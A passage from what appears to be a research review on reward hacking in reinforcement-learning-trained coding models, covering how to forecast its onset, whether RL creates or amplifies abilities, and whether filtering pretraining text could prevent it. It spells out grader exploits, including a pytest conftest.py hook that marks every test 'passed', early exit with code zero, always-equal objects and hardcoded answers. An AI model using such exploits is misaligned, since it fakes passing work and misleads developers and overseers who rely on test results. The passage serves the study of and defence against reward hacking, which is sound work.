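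In one of the eight cases, which used a low learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because the real and simulated runs never reached the threshold, and the analysis recorded the final step as their onset. Including this case makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Without it, the average error is about 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method, so the simulator is still much more accurate.

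The simulator predicts when exploits take over but not which one, because it puts every exploit in an environment into a single category, although the method would allow more. It also needs earlier runs in the same environment in which some model learned to hack. If the starting model never used an exploit on a problem, the simulator has to assign a small positive probability to exploits on that problem.

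The prediction also depends on which behaviour counts as an exploit. In its other environment, where hardcoding overtook errors that had been more common, *SimHack* counted a program as hardcoding only if it passed every visible example and failed every other test. One such program, meant to count the ways of colouring a grid, returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others.

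### Signs that appear before the exploits

The model's own answers may also predict hacking. Beigi and colleagues repeated their direct questions about the same finished submissions throughout training. The model's ability to judge correctness passed their threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the grader's verdict at step 47, and its ability to explain the exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking, which they defined as exploits in at least 25% of submissions at two consecutive checks, began at about step 164.

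A combined score measures the share of exploiting submissions on which the model showed all three abilities. Some copies of the model had a high score while using exploits in less than 5% of their submissions. Twenty steps later, their average rate was 37%. Other copies had a low score but were using exploits in 15–30% of submissions, and they reached only 25%. A model that rarely cheats may therefore be closer to widespread cheating than one that cheats more often.

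The score and the exploit rate both rise during training, so a high score may partly reflect how far the run has progressed. The number of training steps might predict the onset almost as well. Comparing different runs at the same step would show whether the score predicts the onset independently of training progress.

The researchers also looked for these abilities in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. When they removed the patterns linked to the three abilities, the exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. The patterns therefore seem to play some part in hacking. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* studied a much smaller model with a planted bug in its grader. Tests on activations detected exploits almost perfectly, but simple checks of the output did just as well. This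 is weak evidence about forecasting, because the experiment concerned detection and the model learned only obvious exploits.

In an example from about step 40, the model was already submitting always-equal objects, believing they were valid solutions. It became able to explain the exploit only much later. A model can therefore come to understand an exploit during reinforcement learning after first using it by mistake.

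### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or amplifies them

This touches on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models on mathematics, code and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning, and measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

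The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another run, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. The original model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions.

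Distillation, in which a model imitates solutions from a stronger one, instead raised the curve at every *k*, which Yue and colleagues take as a sign of new reasoning patterns. Countdown-Code's demonstrations were also a form of distillation, and they led to cheating in models that had not learned it from reinforcement learning alone.

Several later papers dispute the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@256 to training for too long on problems the model already solves. In a fixed set of problems that the base model could not solve at pass@256, some became solvable during training. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's level. ProRL, a 2025 experiment with prolonged reinforcement learning, also found gains beyond the base model. According to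 *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these gains appeared on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, while performance on other tasks plateaued.

The two sides disagree partly because they have no common standard for what a model can already do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes that a model's abilities include every problem it would eventually solve with unlimited attempts. But a language model normally gives every finite response a nonzero probability, so a model that samples from its full distribution would already have every ability by this definition, and training could not add any. Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would succeed with an astronomical number of attempts, so they used values of *k*, the number of attempts per problem, that are practical to run.

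A pass@256 test samples far fewer attempts than a training run, so a model can fail a problem on every attempt in the test and still readily learn to solve it in training. After 256 straight failures, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

Sampling settings can also make a rare behaviour impossible. The runs in *SimHack* used top-*p* sampling with a cut-off of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely next tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If an exploit requires a token outside that set, no rollout will contain the exploit until training makes the token likely enough to be included. Yue and colleagues applied the same cut-off when they tested their models, so some of the original models' rarest solutions could not appear in the results.

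*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so its probability falls exponentially with the number of steps. Training on problems the model can already solve makes the individual steps more reliable, which can make a previously inaccessible solution reachable. The exploit described earlier requires 23 choices. If the model makes each one correctly half the time, it finds the exploit about once in 8.4 million attempts. If practice on honest problems raises each probability to 80%, it finds the exploit about once in 170 attempts. A training run that would probably have missed the exploit at the start would then sample it regularly, without the model learning any new step.

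The configuration file exploit might involve creating an extra file, giving it the name that pytest looks for and writing code that alters the report. Training on ordinary software projects could make each step more reliable without rewarding the exploit itself. The exploit would still depend on what the model learned about pytest in pretraining, but sampling the starting model might not reveal that the exploit could emerge later.

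If reinforcement learning only amplifies behaviors the starting model already has, developers could find the exploits a run can learn by drawing a large sample from that model before training. If reinforcement learning can also assemble new abilities, this search will miss some exploits, and developers would have to keep looking as the model changes. Both sides can accept that training cannot reinforce a response until it appears in a rollout. They disagree about how much the model can change during a run, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the question unresolved.

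Training tends to narrow a model's range, which matters for exploits as well. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends recording which problems the base model could solve and the trained model no longer can. The same kind of record for exploits would show whether learning one makes the others rarer. After Beigi and colleagues repaired two of the three exploits, their model could still switch to whichever one remained, so it had not lost the alternatives by step 180.

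However, results on honest problem-solving may not carry over directly to exploits, because each mathematics problem needs its own solution, while one replacement test function works on every problem in the environment.

A direct test would compare the exploits a model uses after training with those in a very large sample taken before training. *SimHack* already has such an earlier sample, with about a million rollouts from a single starting model. If the planned data release includes those rollouts, others could sort the replacement test functions by type and check whether any type that spread during training was missing from the earlier sample.

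## Whether removing the knowledge would remove the exploits

If reading about an exploit makes a model more likely to learn it, developers might prevent the exploit by leaving that text out of pretraining. This would act before reinforcement learning begins, so developers would not have to find every loophole in every grader. The proposal needs four premises:

1. Adding knowledge of exploits to a model raises its exploit rate.
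2. Removing knowledge that a model would ordinarily have lowers its exploit rate.
3. Developers can remove the knowledge without making the model worse at coding.
4. The model will not work out the exploits anyway.

There is fair evidence that adding knowledge raises exploit rates under some conditions. Golechha and colleagues' Olmo models learned the pytest exploits after document training, although their GPT-OSS models did not. The other premises are much less certain. No published experiment appears to have filtered text about reward hacking out of pretraining and then trained the model against a leaky grader, and none of the exploit experiments described so far filtered out the documentation of test software. The closest evidence comes from experiments that filtered out other subjects.

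### Removing text is not the reverse of adding it

Tice and colleagues tested both adding and removing text about AI misbehaviour. Besides the models trained with added stories, they trained one on data from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. They replaced the removed documents with others from the remaining data, so that every model was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

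The table shows how often each model chose the bad option in the two-option scenarios. The last column gives results after finetuning and preference tuning, with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Change to the training text | Questions matching the stories | Textbook questions | Matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 34% |
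| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing the discussion of AI had a larger effect on the base model than adding bad examples throughout training, so the amount of such discussion ordinarily found in training data may matter. However, the unfiltered model was the most likely to favour an answer because of its position. That bias pushes a score on two-option questions towards 50% and may account for part of the gap.

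Post-training reduced the benefit of filtering to six percentage points. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout made bad choices less often than the filtered model. The effect of adding text is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of removing it.

The timing of the added text mattered a lot. Half a billion tokens of bad examples at the end of training raised the rate to 74%, while about eleven times as many tokens spread throughout training raised it to only 51%. The documents in the pytest experiments also came late and in concentrated form, so those experiments probably exaggerate how much developers would gain by removing the same information from scattered pages.

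These results show what a model chooses when given both options, so they tell us more about its willingness to use an exploit than about whether it would think of one. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and none of their benchmarks tests coding. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether such effects survive later training. In one experiment it cites, the benefits of documents about a model's principles persisted through reinforcement learning, but in OpenAI's experiment, the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training.

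Khalifa and colleagues came closer to testing removal against a leaky grader. They prevented cheating by removing the cheating examples from their finetuning data. But those examples were demonstrations for the model to imitate, and the researchers could identify each one by checking whether its answer was correct. Researchers couldn't use a check like that to find the web pages that make an exploit easier to think of.

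### Filtering out facts

Filters have worked well for specialised biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to be ignorant of facts related to biological weapons. They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 biology papers. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of those terms, which amounted to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a less strict version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

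The filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous questions when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare the options. Their scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not fall. Finetuning them on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, over 10,000 steps, did not fully restore the knowledge. Anthropic also reports that filtering its pretraining data reduced a model's harmful knowledge without otherwise degrading its capabilities.

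This suggests that reinforcement learning, which supplies no documents, would not simply restore the facts about pytest that a filter had removed. But a coding model could learn an exploit by trial and error, because it gets a reward whenever one of its programs happens to fool the grader, while a biology model can't discover how a virus behaves by answering questions about it.

A coding model may also find the missing facts in its prompt or in files it can open. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Similarly, a coding agent that can open files may be able to read pytest's source code, because pytest has to be installed for the tests to run. Filtering would therefore protect best when the model answers in a single response, without tools or hints.

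Filtering training data has worked less well against tendencies than against facts. In two experiments that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that need no precise knowledge. If so, a filter might keep a model from learning about the pytest report hook but would be less likely to keep it from trying to cheat.

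Removing discussions of reward hacking could even be harmful, because those discussions also explain why it is wrong. A model that had never read them might still find an exploit by accident and be less able to recognise it as cheating. Tice and colleagues make a similar point about their filtered model, which had seen few examples of an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

Developers can add corrected examples to the training data instead of removing knowledge of exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language model, describes how the developers collected cases in which the model had hacked coding tasks. In each case, the model reflected on its faulty reasoning, revised that step and continued with the task as specified. The developers included the corrected examples in mid-training and found that they improved the model's alignment. They still screened the training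 environments for loopholes and audited them during training.

### What ordinary documentation gives away

The proposal covers two kinds of text, one much more useful to a coding model than the other. Research papers and news stories about reward hacking contribute little to programming skill, so developers could probably leave them out. When Tice and colleagues removed almost all discussion of AI from their training data, their models' average score on seven general benchmarks fell by only one percentage point. Documentation of test software is harder to leave out, because programmers expect a coding model to write and repair tests.

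That documentation is enough to suggest report rewriting, the exploit that seems to require the most specialised knowledge. A programmer can learn all of the following from pytest's manual:

- pytest automatically loads a file called conftest.py, which projects use to share set-up code between tests.
- A hook in that file, which is a function that pytest calls at a set moment, can inspect and change the report on each test. Developers use it to save extra details about failures, for example.
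- Each report has a field called "outcome", whose value is "passed", "failed" or "skipped".

The exploit is to have the hook set every outcome to "passed". None of these facts is about cheating, and each has an ordinary use, so a filter that removed only papers on reward hacking would leave them all in place.

A narrower filter could remove just the pages about the hook. The model could still write most tests, though it would be worse at customising reports. The filter would also have to search public code, since many projects contain working examples of it. Nobody has measured how much coding skill the model would lose, and the general benchmarks in the biology experiment can't show it.

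Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave the knowledge needed for the early exit, because Python's documentation explains that a program can end itself and that an exit code of zero means success. Anyone writing command-line tools needs to know this. Three of the four models that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained on documents favoured the early exit anyway. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, removing all knowledge of exploit C would barely change the total, because nearly every attempt used A.

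### Working out the exploit anyway

Some models, including Beigi and colleagues' Qwen model, have learned exploits by trial and error without added documents, hints or demonstrations, so filtering out such material could not have prevented the exploits.

Models can also apply what they know about software to new loopholes. EleutherAI's models did this with kinds of exploit that were not in their finetuning data. But nobody had filtered their pretraining data, so this does not show that they could have done it without training on the relevant documentation.

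A filter that makes an exploit rarer may only delay it. Suppose filtering lowers an exploit's starting rate from 1 in 10,000 rollouts to 1 in a million, and each step samples 1,024 rollouts. The average wait for the first appearance rises from about 10 steps to about 980. Most runs of 100 steps would then never sample the exploit, but a run of 1,000 steps would still have a 64% chance of sampling it. These figures assume that the rate stays constant, but learning another exploit could raise it.

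### Keeping new threats out of public text

Nathan Hu and colleagues found that documents about a Claude that hacks can increase hacking, which raised the related question of whether people should describe new AI threats in public. The argument for secrecy is that developers collect training data from the web, so a detailed account of a threat may reach the models it describes. Researchers could instead share the account privately with people able to act on it. The argument is strongest for threats that are new, hard to think of without specialist knowledge, or especially harmful. A previously unknown loophole in a widely used test framework could meet the first two conditions.

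Secrecy would deprive researchers outside the main laboratories of the latest ideas, and authors of the corrections that public discussion brings. The amounts of text tested were also far larger than a few authors could produce. The 59 million tokens behind most of the change in Nathan Hu and colleagues' experiment would fill about 22,000 posts of 2,000 words each. Realistic post-training then removed the most harmful effects, and training on documents saying that Claude never hacks reduced hacking.

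This argument about dose is convincing for general claims that models cheat, but less so for descriptions of a specific technique. A few accurate descriptions might teach a model a fact about software, especially if they spread into manuals and tutorials. Tice and colleagues also leave open whether a fixed amount of text can influence a model's behaviour regardless of how much other training data there is. If it can, a small number of posts could still be harmful even if they made up a tiny share of the data.

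Adding a disclaimer to documents about exploits may not stop models from learning the exploits. *Research note on negated reward hacking* cites evidence that models finetuned on documents calling a claim false can come to believe the claim. It asks whether documents that describe exploits as false would still teach them.

A better compromise is to publish sensitive posts but keep them out of training data. A website could show them only to readers who log in, and developers could exclude pages known to contain them. Copies and summaries elsewhere would still end up in the data, but researchers could keep discussing threats openly. For the three pytest exploits, secrecy would achieve little, because the documentation they rely on has long been public.

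### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could settle much of this by pretraining four versions of one model: one on all the text, one without the discussions of reward hacking, one without the documentation and code that explain how to alter test reports, and one without either. A fifth version, trained without an equal amount of unrelated programming text, would show whether removing any code has the same effect. As in the biology experiment, other documents would replace whatever the filters removed.

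Before reinforcement learning, the researchers would ask each version about the exploits to check that the filters had worked. They would also measure how many problems each version solved honestly, since a loss of coding skill could help exploits spread and hide the benefit of filtering. They would then describe report rewriting in full to a copy of each version. If the filtered copies could carry it out, filtering would have removed the knowledge but not the coding skill needed to use it.

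All versions would then go through the same reinforcement learning, with no hints in the prompt and no access to pytest's files. The researchers would count exploits of every type, including hardcoding, throughout training. The table gives the possible results of removing the documentation about test reports.

| Change compared with the unfiltered model | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Report rewriting disappears and the total exploit rate falls | Removing the knowledge works for this grader |
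| Report rewriting disappears but early exits replace it | Knowledge affects which exploit the model learns, but removing it does not reduce cheating |
| Report rewriting appears later | Removing the knowledge only delays the exploit |
| Nothing changes | The model inferred the technique, or the filter missed too much |

If the unfiltered model always settled on the early exit, the researchers would learn nothing about report rewriting from this comparison. They should therefore repeat the training with a harness in which report rewriting is the only loophole.

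Each version would need several runs, because chance affects the onset of hacking, as the repeated runs in *SimHack* show. Suppose filtering has no effect and the model learns report rewriting in half of the runs. With two runs of each version, the chance that both runs with report rewriting come from the unfiltered model is 1 in 6. With five runs of each, the chance that all five come from the unfiltered model is 1 in 252.

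Pretraining would be the main expense. Tice and colleagues estimate about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000, for each of their models, so five would cost about $175,000. The runs in *SimHack* averaged about 28 GPU hours each, although they used smaller models. The real cost would probably be higher, because Tice and colleagues trained mainly on general web text, and these models would need enough code in their training data to attempt the problems. Deleting the knowledge from a finished model would be cheaper, but Anthropic warns that existing methods can struggle to remove information completely without damaging other abilities. If a model treated this way later used report rewriting, researchers could not tell whether it had rediscovered the exploit or had never fully lost the knowledge.
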